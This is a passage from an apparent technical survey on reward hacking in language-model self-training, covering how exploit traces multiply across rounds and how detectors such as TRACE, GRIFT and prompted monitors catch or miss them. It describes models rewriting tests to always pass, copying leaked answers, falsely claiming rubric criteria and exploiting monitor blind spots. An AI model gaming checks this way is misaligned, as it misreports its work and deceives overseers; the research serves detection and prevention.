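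*RobustFT* (Luo, Luo et al., 2024) applied a similar check to a fixed dataset of questions and answers. It compared each recorded answer with two predictions from the same language model, one direct and one made after several rounds of reasoning and reflection. When the three answers disagreed, the method generated a new one using similar, trusted examples. It then kept the half of the new answers that the model was most confident about.

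On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama-3.1 8B scored 65.3% before fine-tuning. With 30% of the training answers wrong, ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 59.5% and RobustFT raised it to 68.2%. With 70% wrong, ordinary fine-tuning scored 37.3% and RobustFT scored 67.6%. RobustFT protects well against wrong answers, but an exploit that reaches the right answer would pass its check because all three answers would match.

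A more promising design for catching exploits would restrict what one peer can see or do, because a peer can't use a hint it never sees or test files it can't access. The team doesn't need to know exactly where the leak is. For example, running the peer without internet access keeps it from looking up published solutions, though it also rules out problems that require online research. Using models from different families can also help, because some learn exploits that others don't, but both may still find an easy one.

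Such a peer could score the first model's traces. In the earlier example where a model copies the answer 6 from a problem ID, a peer that isn't given the ID may assign 6 the same probability as any other digit, which gives that token a loss of 2.3. After a valid derivation, the same answer would have a low loss. The team would still have to look at the losses of individual tokens instead of the average over the trace.

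The team could also train on the restricted peer's own accepted traces, which can't contain the exploit that the restriction blocks. In the invented pool, honest attempts on hard problems pass only 5% of the time, so 20 attempts would give each hard problem a 64% chance of at least one genuine solution. Generating those attempts takes far more computing time than filtering existing traces. Restricting the peer also doesn't prevent exploits that need only the question, such as a lucky guess or an answer memorized in earlier training.

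## How exploit traces multiply over rounds of training

Methods for noisy labels assume a fixed dataset, but a model in self-training generates its own training data. When it learns an exploit from one round's traces, it generates more exploit traces for the next round, so a contamination rate that looked harmless at first can keep growing.

### Multiplying the odds

Suppose a share *e* of a model's attempts use an exploit and the rest are honest. The verifier accepts exploits with probability *h* and honest attempts with probability *s*. Out of *N* attempts, the outcome filter keeps *Neh* exploits and *N*(1 − *e*)*s* honest solutions. If the fine-tuned model then uses the exploit as often as the kept traces do, its new share *e′* satisfies

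$$\frac{e'}{1-e'} = \frac{h}{s}\cdot\frac{e}{1-e}$$

Each round of training multiplies the odds that a trace is an exploit by *h*/*s*, where *h* is the pass rate of exploits and *s* is the pass rate of honest attempts. Over *n* rounds, the odds are multiplied by (*h*/*s*)<sup>n</sup>. If exploits always pass and honest attempts pass half the time, the odds double every round. The table assumes *h* = 1 and starts with exploits making up 1.2% of traces, which is odds of 12 to 988.

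| Honest attempts that pass | After 1 round | After 4 rounds | After 7 rounds | Rounds until half are exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 2.5% | 42 |
| 50% | 2.4% | 16% | 61% | 6.4 |
| 5% | 20% | over 99% | over 99% | 1.5 |

On the hard problems in the invented pool, the first round raises the share of exploit traces from 15% to 78%, as calculated earlier, and a second raises it to 99%.

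An exploit spreads only if it passes the verifier more often than honest reasoning does. A blind guess among five options passes 20% of the time. On problems where honest reasoning passes half the time, each round multiplies the odds of guessing by 0.4, so guessing dies out. It spreads on problems where honest reasoning passes less than 20% of the time. Random verifier errors don't favour any particular kind of response, which is one reason they harm training less than exploits do.

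### What slows the growth

The formula holds *s* constant, but training usually makes a model better at solving problems honestly. If *s* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, the exploit share after five rounds is 7.4% instead of 28%. If *s* reached 1, the share would stop changing. The earlier comparison of filtered fine-tuning with reinforcement learning assumed this, so the exploit share there stayed at 78%. A real model probably falls between these cases, and closer to constant *s* on the problems it finds hardest.

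The formula also assumes large samples. With 200 attempts and an exploit rate of 1.2%, there is a 9% chance that no exploit appears, in which case the model can't learn it from the kept traces. The formula treats every problem alike, but a real exploit may begin on hard problems and carry over to easy ones.

The growth also depends on the training pipeline. Exploit traces can keep multiplying even when each round fine-tunes the original model afresh, as in ReST-EM, because the latest model still generates the traces. Stopping after one round, as rejection-sampling fine-tuning does, means they multiply only once. Removing duplicates, as Yuan and colleagues did, should slow the growth of exploits with stock wording, since it would reduce many near-identical traces to a few.

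Adding solutions from outside the loop can limit the growth of the exploit share. Suppose exploit-free human solutions make up half of every training set. With *h* = 1 and *s* = 0.5, the filter roughly doubles the exploit share in each round, and the human solutions then halve it. After seven rounds the share is 1.1%, compared with 61% without the human solutions. With *s* = 0.05, the same mixture would be far too weak to limit the growth.

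### Growth during reinforcement learning

The same reasoning applies to any habit that tends to come with reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a general version and find that it matches the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a trait that anyone can see in an output, the change in its average level *T* over one training step is

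$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, z)$$

where *z* measures the trait in an output (1 if the trace contains the exploit, 0 if not) and ω is the factor by which the step changes that output's probability. In filtering and refitting, ω is the output's chance of acceptance divided by the average acceptance rate, and the equation reduces to the odds formula. In both versions, a trait that appears in no output can't grow.

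They tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggestion such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, the models ignored them. The models therefore learned to copy even though every answer was scored correctly. This fits the odds formula if the model's own arithmetic was initially right between a quarter and half of the time, so that copying was rewarded more often than calculating when the suggestions were right at least half the time.

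The equation's estimate of the total change was within 0.033 of the measured change. As Soubki and colleagues acknowledge, the equation accounts for changes between two versions of a model but doesn't forecast later changes.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does attempt a forecast. The company trained Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, partly with GRPO. It models the log-odds *L* of a behaviour as

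$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2c\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, *g* is how many standard deviations its reward lies above that of the alternatives, and *c* is a constant of the training setup. In the filtering model, the log-odds rise by the same amount every round. Here the rate depends on how common the behaviour is, because a rare behaviour appears in few of the attempts that drive each update. At a share of 1.2%, the log-odds rise about 21 times more slowly than at 50%. An exploit can therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly.

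Reflection AI fitted the constant on one run and applied the same approach to the reward itself. Across 318 runs, predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79. The behaviour equation also predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards, using measurements taken before training from a few dozen groups of attempts. A sample that small would probably miss an exploit that appears once in several thousand attempts.

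A rare behaviour may also vanish before it can spread. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes agents playing a game in which a familiar key usually works but switching to a hammer is sometimes better. When 1 in 23 decisions in the earlier training data showed the switch, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to make it. When the switch was rarer, reinforcement learning strengthened the existing preference for the key. In one run, though, the probability of switching under one rule rose by 93 percentage points without the agent ever trying the hammer under that rule. The habit must have carried over from other rules, which a formula that treats each problem separately can't explain.

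Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which a behaviour's growth depends on how common it already is. If exploits grow this way, the fine-tuning before reinforcement learning matters a great deal, because a few exploit traces in the fine-tuning data might be enough to start an exploit's growth.

### An experiment with 1.2% exploits

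*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an arithmetic game in which the model has to combine some numbers, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, to reach a target, using each number exactly once. The model receives two Python files. One, solution.py, holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer. The other, test.py, checks the answer. The model has to return both files, so it can fill in the blank honestly, change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the test to accept anything.

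The observed reward, called the proxy reward, is 1 if the returned test passes. The intended reward, or true reward, is 1 if the answer solves the original problem, which a separate program can check exactly. Training used the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting. The true reward served only to measure hacking, meaning attempts that earned the proxy reward but not the true reward.

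Of about 16,000 traces collected from OpenAI's o4-mini, the 15,599 that passed the test were kept. About 187 of these (1.2%) were exploits. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it sometimes cheated without being asked to, for example by making the test always return True. This was distillation rather than self-training, because a stronger model wrote the traces, but the outcome filter worked in the same way.

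Eight Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters first went through reinforcement learning without this fine-tuning. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack, while the other six got better at the game.

Fine-tuning on the filtered traces changed the outcome for some of those six. Their hacking rates were still close to zero right after fine-tuning, so a test then would have revealed little. During reinforcement learning, the rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90%. Going from 1.2% to 85% multiplies the odds by about 470, which would take almost nine rounds of doubling. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may explain its resistance, but they didn't test this.

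Reward hacking displaced legitimate attempts at the task. It appeared when the true reward had levelled off or, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, as the true reward fell. These two models produced fewer of the correct solutions they were already capable of.

The traces also influenced which exploit a model used. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test in nearly all of its hacks. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had found its exploit without the traces, always changed the target instead. Unlike a wrong label on a photograph, an exploit trace contains instructions for producing another one.

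The habit carried over to other programming tasks, although in a different form. Khalifa and colleagues showed the models up to three tests per task from HumanEval, a set of Python problems, and hid the rest. GPT-5-nano then judged which programs had passed the visible tests by hacking, such as by returning the expected values. The share of hacks rose from 3% in the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 38% at the end of reinforcement learning, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On harder LeetCode problems, the final rates were 10% to 14%. The judge's agreement with human annotators was only moderate for some models, so these rates are less reliable than those from the number game.

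### Removing the exploits or penalizing them

In another run, Khalifa and colleagues used the true reward to remove all the exploits from the fine-tuning data, then repeated the same reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition they compared. The verifier still had the same flaw, but the model now had almost no tendency to exploit it.

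This result shows that the exploits in the fine-tuning data caused the later hacking in that model, but clean data may not protect every model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hadn't learned to hack without fine-tuning either, whereas two of the eight models had found an exploit during reinforcement learning with no examples to copy.

The alternative is to penalize exploits during reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. All three penalties brought hacking below 20%, with larger ones working faster, and the true reward recovered. Telling the model not to touch the test also suppressed hacking, but the stricter of two such instructions drove the true reward to zero. Penalties require detecting tampering in every batch. This is easy here because a program can compare the returned files with the originals, but it would be much harder for an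 exploit that doesn't change the files.

### Diluting exploits with clean data

With an ordinary dataset, a team can dilute wrong labels by collecting more correct ones. In the odds model, doing this once only delays the growth of exploit traces. Adding enough genuine traces to cut the initial exploit share from 1.2% to 0.12% delays the growth by 3.3 rounds if the odds double each round, and by less than one round if they grow twentyfold. The team would have to add genuine traces every round to keep the share down.

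Even in the first round, dilution helps only if a model responds to the share of exploits rather than their number. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 traces with different shares of exploits. The table gives the approximate hacking rates the models reached during later reinforcement learning.

| Model | 5% exploits | 10% or 20% exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80%, but sooner |
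| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45% to 52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45% to 52% |

They conclude that the effect depends on the share of exploits in the dataset, and contrast this with Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that a fixed number of poisoned samples was enough to compromise a model regardless of dataset size. They suggest that their much smaller models need a higher concentration. But the dataset size was fixed at 2,000, so raising the share from 5% to 20% also raised the number of exploits from 100 to 400, and this experiment can't show whether the share or the number matters.

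A comparison between their experiments suggests that the share of exploits matters more than the number. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below a 20% hacking rate with 187 exploits among 15,599 traces, but reached about 80% with 100 exploits among 2,000 traces. The larger dataset also meant more fine-tuning on honest solutions, which may have made hacking less rewarding by raising *s*. Results for Qwen2.5-3B are consistent with this explanation. It hacked about 60% of problems after reinforcement learning alone, but fewer after fine-tuning on mostly genuine traces, even when a fifth were exploits.

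Adding clean data to poisoned data can also teach a model a backdoor that the poisoned data alone does not. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a teacher model told to answer in German wrote lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on a few thousand of these poisoned lists still answered in English. The same teacher, without the German instruction, then wrote clean lists for other users. When the student trained on both kinds of list, it answered in German whenever the prompt contained the name Michael and in English otherwise.

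A likely explanation is that the clean lists teach the student what normal output looks like for everyone else, so it links the unusual pattern to Michael. Similarly, if a training set contains genuine solutions to easy problems and exploits on hard ones, adding more genuine solutions might teach the model to cheat only when it is stuck. A team that tested the model on problems it could solve would then see no hacking. This is speculation, since the experiment used number lists rather than exploits, but it is a reason to test dilution before relying on it.

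### Claims of success that earn a high score

Exploits can also arise from fine-tuning when the verifier is a language model, as Wang, Shi and colleagues found in *OPD Before RL* (2026).

They compared two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning in which a judge scores each answer against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria). In both, a larger teacher model had access to the rubric and the student model didn't. One group of students trained on answers the teacher had written. The other group wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, a method called on-policy distillation.

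On a set of science questions, the students that had copied the teacher's answers increasingly claimed to meet the criteria instead of meeting them. One that was asked to derive a formula from statistical physics wrote that the derivation was complete, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks. A student from the other group worked on the derivation and got 0.648.

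After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the answers from the first group and 1.7% of those from the second. Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers without giving credit for mere claims. The first group's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second group's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

The teacher wrote its answers to satisfy a rubric, so some of them probably mentioned the criteria, and the students could have learned to do the same by copying them. But the two groups differed in other ways. Copying made the students' outputs less varied, which may have left them fewer ways to improve without exploiting the rubric. The size of the drop seems to depend on the model, the judge or the stage of training. When a different judge had to quote supporting text for each criterion, students prepared by copying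 scored 0.682 and 0.815 on the same benchmark, depending on their size.

### Habits that pay on every task

The odds model follows one exploit on one kind of problem, but developers train models on many kinds at once. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It is meant to let researchers test competing explanations of these changes quantitatively.

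More varied reinforcement learning may make reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about what will earn reward, more likely to emerge. This hypothesis comes from a toy model, *Physics of RL*, in which enough variety can make such reasoning dominant even if it starts out very rare. Suppose training covers ten equally common kinds of task, and each has an exploit that works nowhere else. Each exploit then earns reward on only a tenth of the problems, while a general habit of working out what the grader checks can earn reward on all of them. Varied training data may therefore protect against narrow exploits while encouraging a broader habit that finds new ones.

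A model can seek reward without exploiting a flaw, as Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. Meinke describes a model that considers hard-coding the expected test results, decides that a grader would probably catch it, and solves the task properly. Its trace would pass any check of what the model did, so a filter that removed every exploit would keep it. Reasoning about the grader could therefore spread from round to round even in a dataset with a contamination rate of zero.

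## Selecting traces by how the answer was reached

Khalifa and colleagues could remove every exploit from their fine-tuning data because a separate program checked each answer against the original puzzle. An exploit that reaches the right answer would pass that check. To detect one, a team needs evidence about how the model reached the answer: whether the answer depends on a leak, how early the model had the answer, what can be learned from the text, or how the trace would change the model in training. LogicGuide's certificates provided such evidence for logic puzzles, but most problems have no tool that can verify every inference.

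### Changing the hint

In a *counterfactual test*, the team alters the suspected leak and checks whether the answer changes with it. If they replace the leaked 6 in the problem's ID with a 9, a model that copies the leak will answer 9.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, used false hints because these are a stricter test than deleting the hint. As in the test described earlier, any failure with a false hint counted as an exploit. They also studied flawed verifiers, including one that accepted any negative number. In that case they could regrade the same answer with a verifier that lacked the flaw, without running the model again.

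The model may also give some other wrong answer, such as 5, which is harder to interpret. On the hard problems in the invented pool, honest attempts pass only 5% of the time, so a single rerun would fail for about 81 of the 85 genuine traces even if the model ignored the ID. Counting only answers that match the false hint avoids most of these false alarms, and so does repeating the test.

A team can run this test only after it has found the leak. By then it can often delete the leak and generate new traces, so the test is most useful for checking the accuracy of detectors that don't need to know the exploit in advance.

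### Forcing an early answer

Wang, Joshi and colleagues designed TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation) to detect exploits that aren't visible in the text. It relies on exploits being easier than honest solutions, so a model using one can earn the reward long before its written reasoning ends.

1. Cut the reasoning off at several points, such as 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length.
2. At each cut, make the model answer immediately. For mathematics, they sampled five answers per cut.
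3. Average the verifier's rewards for those answers.
4. Plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept, and compute the area under the curve.

If *R*(*f*) is the average reward after a fraction *f* of the reasoning, the score is

$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 R(f)\,df$$

Suppose an exploit earns an average reward of 0.8 when the reasoning is cut at 20%, and 1 at every later cut, including the end. It scores about 0.96, while a genuine solution with rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 at the same cuts scores about 0.36. The method flags traces that score above the model's average score before reinforcement learning.

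TRACE uses the verifier's reward, so it can also detect exploits that end in a wrong answer. One model learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of its answer to satisfy the flawed verifier. The text contained little evidence of the exploit for a monitor to find, but when the model was forced to answer early, its answers were already negative.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged traces that are exploits with the share of exploits that are flagged. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on leaked mathematics answers, TRACE scored close to a perfect 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter monitor levelled off near 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor scored below 0.1. The researchers also split traces into two groups by TRACE score and showed both groups to a language model, which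 correctly identified the problem ID as the leak. TRACE can therefore help a team find a leak it didn't know about.

In self-training, TRACE misses more exploits if the starting model already uses them, because they raise the average score that sets the threshold. TRACE is also unreliable on multiple-choice questions, where a model may settle on an option before it starts to reason.

Genuine traces can score highly too. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) forced models to answer early on ordinary tasks without planted leaks, and treated everything after the first correct answer as padding. A detector trained on these labels flagged 26.7% of one model's solutions to competitive programming problems. If a genuine trace reaches the answer a third of the way through and spends the rest rechecking it, its TRACE score will be about two thirds. Filtering by TRACE would then remove quick solutions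 to easy problems along with the exploits.

Losing those traces may not matter much. When Parekh and Goyal gave padded attempts no reward during reinforcement learning, the flagged share fell to 7.6%. Final accuracy was 18.3%, compared with 21.4% after ordinary training, a difference of only four of the 131 problems.

### Having a model read the trace

The most direct approach is to have a language model read each trace and judge whether it solved the problem. This works best when the exploit has to appear in the text. Wang, Joshi and colleagues disguised some hints as arithmetic, such as 3×3+3 in place of 12. The model then had to work out the hint in writing, which their largest monitor caught more easily than it caught the model copying a plain answer.

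Monitors can also misjudge an exploit that is visible in the trace. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that monitors often passed a trace as harmless because the user had accepted the result, and that they tended to dismiss degenerate code as poor engineering. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that when a monitor can't detect an exploit at all, the trained model still uses it at high rates after filtering.

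The opposite error is to reject good traces. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, tested judges on solutions with correct answers and found that many caught most of the flawed ones but also objected to trivial faults, such as fractions left unsimplified. They then trained a judge with 4 billion parameters to find the first wrong step. A judge that only says "flawed" or "sound" can be right by guessing, like a model on a multiple-choice test. For flawed solutions that the judge correctly identified, the reward was therefore

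$$R = 1 - \frac{|\hat t - t^*|}{n}$$

where *t̂* is the step the judge blamed, *t*\* is the first wrong step according to a larger model, and *n* is the number of steps. The trained judge outperformed the larger model that had supplied its labels.

A team can also limit false alarms directly. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) had judges score traces from 0 to 10 and set a separate threshold for each judge and environment, so that each judge flagged 5% of legitimate traces. In the invented pool, this would remove 241 of the 4,825 genuine traces. That loss is acceptable if it is spread evenly, but a judge that tends to flag long or unusual solutions could remove all 85 genuine traces on hard problems, as small-loss selection did.

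With enough labels, a trained detector can do much better than a prompted monitor. Jiang and colleagues measured how often a detector scores a trace with a shortcut above a trace without one on the same problem. A prompted Qwen3-8B did so 78.5% of the time, compared with 99.7% for a detector trained on the coding model's internal states and simple features of its final files. The prompted monitor did badly only where the coding model could edit the tests.

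The trained detector needed 133,009 labelled traces. The labels covered attempted shortcuts whether or not they worked, which provided many more examples. Where the model could edit the tests, 11,003 training traces contained a shortcut, but only 294 of these passed the visible tests with a program that failed the hidden ones. Traces that an outcome filter discards can therefore help train a detector to find shortcuts in the traces the filter keeps. The exploits in this dataset may be unusually blatant, because the prompt told the model to pass the tests by any means necessary.

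### Gradient fingerprints

GRIFT (Gradient Fingerprint), by Wang, Pham and colleagues, needs far fewer labels. It uses the gradient of a trace's loss rather than the loss itself. The gradient shows how each parameter would have to change to make the trace more likely, and it can differ between two traces that have the same loss.

1. Choose the five layers of the model that change its internal representation the most.
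2. Add small sets of trainable parameters, called adapters, to those layers, and compute the gradient of the trace's loss for the adapters only.
3. Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers with a fixed random projection, and scale the result to length 1. This is the fingerprint.
4. Divide the fingerprints of all the traces into two clusters.
5. Inspect the 16 traces nearest the centre of each cluster, and label the cluster with more genuine traces as the good one.

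Each trace then gets a score

$$S = \frac{e^{-d_-}}{e^{-d_+} + e^{-d_-}}$$

where *d*<sub>−</sub> and *d*<sub>+</sub> are its squared distances from the centres of the exploit cluster and the good cluster. With distances of 0.4 and 0.9, the score is 0.62, so the trace is probably an exploit.

On AR-LSAT, the multiple-choice logic questions, GRIFT had an F1 score of about 0.8, compared with 0.6 for TRACE and 0.4 for a monitor. On code, GRIFT scored about 0.8, TRACE about 0.6 and the monitor about 0.1. The comparison favours GRIFT somewhat, because only GRIFT used inspected examples.

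Simpler features worked less well. On mathematics problems, exploit traces were slightly longer than genuine ones at one checkpoint (1,538 characters against 1,461) and slightly shorter at the next (1,417 against 1,496). Gradient size didn't separate them either, and scaling the fingerprints to length 1 removes that information anyway. Clustering the model's internal states from the same layers gave F1 scores of 0.61 to 0.66 at the first three checkpoints, compared with 0.67 to 0.77 for GRIFT.

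GRIFT failed at step 20 of training on BigMath, a large set of mathematics problems, when 92% of the traces were exploits and its F1 score dropped to 0.16. The clustering method tends to form groups of similar size, so it can split the exploits in two instead of isolating the few genuine traces. In the odds model of the previous section, the exploit rate on hard problems passes this level in the second round of self-training. A very low exploit rate might cause similar trouble, because the two main clusters could then reflect topic or difficulty instead of separating exploits from genuine traces.

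### Fine-tuning on the cleaned traces

Wang, Pham and colleagues also ran the most direct test of removing exploits from self-training data. They trained models by reinforcement learning on problems with leaked answers and stopped before exploits dominated. Each model then wrote new traces for the whole training set. They kept the traces with correct answers, selected a subset either at random, with TRACE, or with GRIFT, and fine-tuned the model on that subset.

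The table gives accuracy on test problems. For BigMath and code, an answer counts as correct only if it passes the counterfactual test. AR-LSAT has no leak to remove, so its column shows ordinary accuracy, which includes lucky guesses.

| Model | BigMath | Code | AR-LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without leaks | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |
| Reinforcement learning with exploits left in | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
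| Starting checkpoint | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuned on TRACE's selection | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuned on GRIFT's selection | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

In the code experiments, self-training on contaminated data with random selection or TRACE left the model worse than before. Both methods also made it rely more on the leaked answer. With the right answer in the prompt, accuracy rose from 49.5% to 54.6% after random selection and to 67.2% after TRACE, but fell to 32.8% after GRIFT.

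On BigMath, 88% of the traces GRIFT selected passed the counterfactual test, compared with 71% for TRACE. Contamination was therefore 12% rather than 29%, but the gain was only 2.1 points, or about nine of the 440 test problems. GRIFT led TRACE by about seven problems out of 230 on AR-LSAT and 21 out of 271 on code, so only the code result is large enough to be fairly convincing.

The remaining 11-point gap to the model trained without leaks can't be attributed to the last 12% of exploits alone, because that model learned from clean problems throughout, while the others started from a checkpoint that had already begun to copy. The experiment didn't include a run using only traces that passed the counterfactual test, which would have separated the two causes.

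The inspected examples can also make the data look cleaner than they are. Wang, Pham and colleagues used GPT-5.3 in place of a human inspector. At five checkpoints on code, it judged 94% to 100% of the inspected traces in the good cluster to be genuine, but only 55% to 59% of the cluster passed the counterfactual test. In the other cluster, 9% to 10% passed. The inspection was enough to identify the better cluster, but a team that used it to estimate contamination would have put the rate at 6% at most, when more than 40% of the cluster failed the test.

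### Labels for individual steps

A *process reward model* scores each step of a trace, so it could in principle identify a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. Its training requires labels for individual steps, which are expensive to get from people. A common substitute is to stop after a step, have a model write *K* continuations, and see how many reach the right answer. The label can be the share that succeed, or simply whether any of them does:

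$$\hat y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_k = a^*], \qquad \hat y_{\text{hard}} = \max_k \mathbf{1}[a_k = a^*]$$

where *a*<sub>k</sub> is the answer of continuation *k* and *a*\* is the right answer.

These labels depend on what the model does after the step as well as on the step itself. Suppose a step is wrong, but 20% of continuations still reach the right answer, as they would by guessing among five options. With eight continuations, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8<sup>8</sup>, so the hard label will be "correct" 83% of the time. If the step is right but only 5% of continuations succeed because the rest of the problem is hard, the label will be "wrong" 66% of the time.

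Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, corrected these errors in two stages. First, a language model read the successful continuations and looked for any that explicitly corrected the step in question. Those no longer counted as evidence that the step was right. Second, they trained a process reward model on the corrected labels and compared its score *r* for each step with the current label *ỹ*:

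$$\tilde y_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } |r - \tilde y| > \delta \\ \tilde y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They retrained the model on the new labels and repeated this while lowering the threshold δ from 0.3 to 0.1. The average F1 score for judging steps on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the second.

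The practical gain was smaller. Using the final model to pick the best of eight solutions to each problem gave an average accuracy of 75.9%, while taking the most common answer, which needs no reward model, gave 75.8%. Xie and colleagues didn't use their model in reinforcement learning.

Their correction also isn't designed for leaked answers. If the model can copy the answer from the problem ID, every continuation can succeed, so even algebra that doesn't help solve the problem is labeled "correct". The first stage would find no corrections to discount. The second stage relies on most labels being right, and a reward model trained on consistently wrong labels will tend to reproduce them.

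A process reward model can still help select traces. *Beyond Correctness* averages the step scores of each trace and keeps the best-scoring correct ones. In a sample from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Claude model judged that 26.3% of correct responses had flawed reasoning. Removing the lower-scoring half eliminated 65.9% of the flawed responses, compared with the 50% expected from random removal. This would reduce the share of flawed responses to about 18%, but would also remove 44% of the sound ones.

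Even this modest filter improved a form of rejection-sampling training in which the model learns only from accepted traces. In *Beyond Correctness*, the average score was 37.75 when the model trained on all eight samples per problem and 39.29 when it trained on four of the eight, chosen by step scores. Step scores worked less well as a reward. When the same study added them to the reward for correct answers, the model learned to pad its solutions with repetitive steps. Ding and colleagues instead rewarded the share of steps before the first error, and their model learned to leave out any step it was unsure of.

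Step labels also allow training on only part of a trace. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi et al., 2026) trained coding agents on failed attempts as well as successful ones. A language model marked the incorrect steps, which stayed in the context but didn't count toward the loss, so the agent could learn to recover from mistakes without learning to make them. This raised the share of software issues resolved by 3.7%, compared with 2.4% from training on successful attempts alone. The method suits the earlier example, in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it. It helps less with a copied answer, because the steps around the copying may be worthless even if none of them is false.

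### Trusted labels and clusters

Like DivideMix, GRIFT sorts examples into two groups, but it relies on inspected traces instead of low loss to decide which group is clean.

A few labels are enough to tell which cluster is the good one. At one BigMath checkpoint, 82% of the traces in the good cluster were genuine, compared with 34% in the other. If a team checked 16 random traces from each cluster without error, it would expect to find about 13 genuine ones in the first and 5 in the second, and the chance of confusing the clusters would be well under 1%. Under El Mansouri and colleagues' bound, estimating error rates for a loss correction could take over a thousand labeled traces of each kind. Jiang and colleagues used still more for their supervised detector, though they didn't establish the minimum needed.

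TRACE needs no labelled traces, but it needs a starting model that rarely uses exploits. A prompted monitor needs neither, but the team must set its threshold using traces they know to be legitimate. A counterfactual test needs a known leak and can then label any number of traces automatically.

GRIFT needs fewer labels because it assumes that exploits and genuine traces form two clusters, but real data may contain more. On AR-LSAT, a third cluster appeared by step 25 and detection got worse. In a pool with several exploits, a common one might form its own cluster while a rare one ended up among the genuine traces. Inspecting the 16 traces nearest the centre of the genuine cluster would probably miss the rare exploit, so a team should also read some traces from that cluster's edges.

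## Filters that miss some exploits, and data with none left

A detector that misses one kind of exploit will probably miss it again in the next round, when the model may produce more traces of that kind. A filter's long-term effect therefore depends on which exploits it misses as well as how many.

### Two monitors that catch 90% of exploits

Suppose a monitor checks the accepted traces and the team deletes the ones it flags. The monitor's *recall* is the share of exploits that it flags. If the recall is *q* and the misses are random, each round of self-training multiplies the odds of an exploit by

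$$\frac{h\,(1-q)}{s}$$

where *h* and *s* are again the rates at which exploits and honest attempts pass the verifier. If exploits always pass, honest attempts pass half the time and the recall is 90%, the multiplier is 0.2, and exploits die out.

Suppose nine in ten exploits overwrite the tests and one in ten hard-codes the expected outputs. A monitor that catches every overwritten test but no hard-coded output also has a recall of 90%. But the odds of hard-coding double every round, as they would without a monitor. The table shows the share of exploits among all traces, starting from 1.2%.

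| Monitor | After 1 round | After 4 rounds | After 7 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 16% | 61% | 93% |
| Misses a random tenth of exploits | 0.24% | 0.002% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| Misses all hard-coded outputs | 0.24% | 1.9% | 13% | 55% |

After one round, the two monitors give equally good results, so a short trial wouldn't show which one the team has. By then, the only exploits that remain with the blind-spot monitor are hard-coded outputs. Its recall has dropped to zero and it flags nothing, which the team would also see if no exploits were left.

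Random misses can be harmful too. Exploits die out only if 1 − *q* is smaller than *s*/*h*. On the hard problems in the invented pool, honest attempts pass 5% of the time. With a recall of 90%, the odds of an exploit would still double every round, and the team would need a recall above 95% to make them fall.

### Training against a known blind spot

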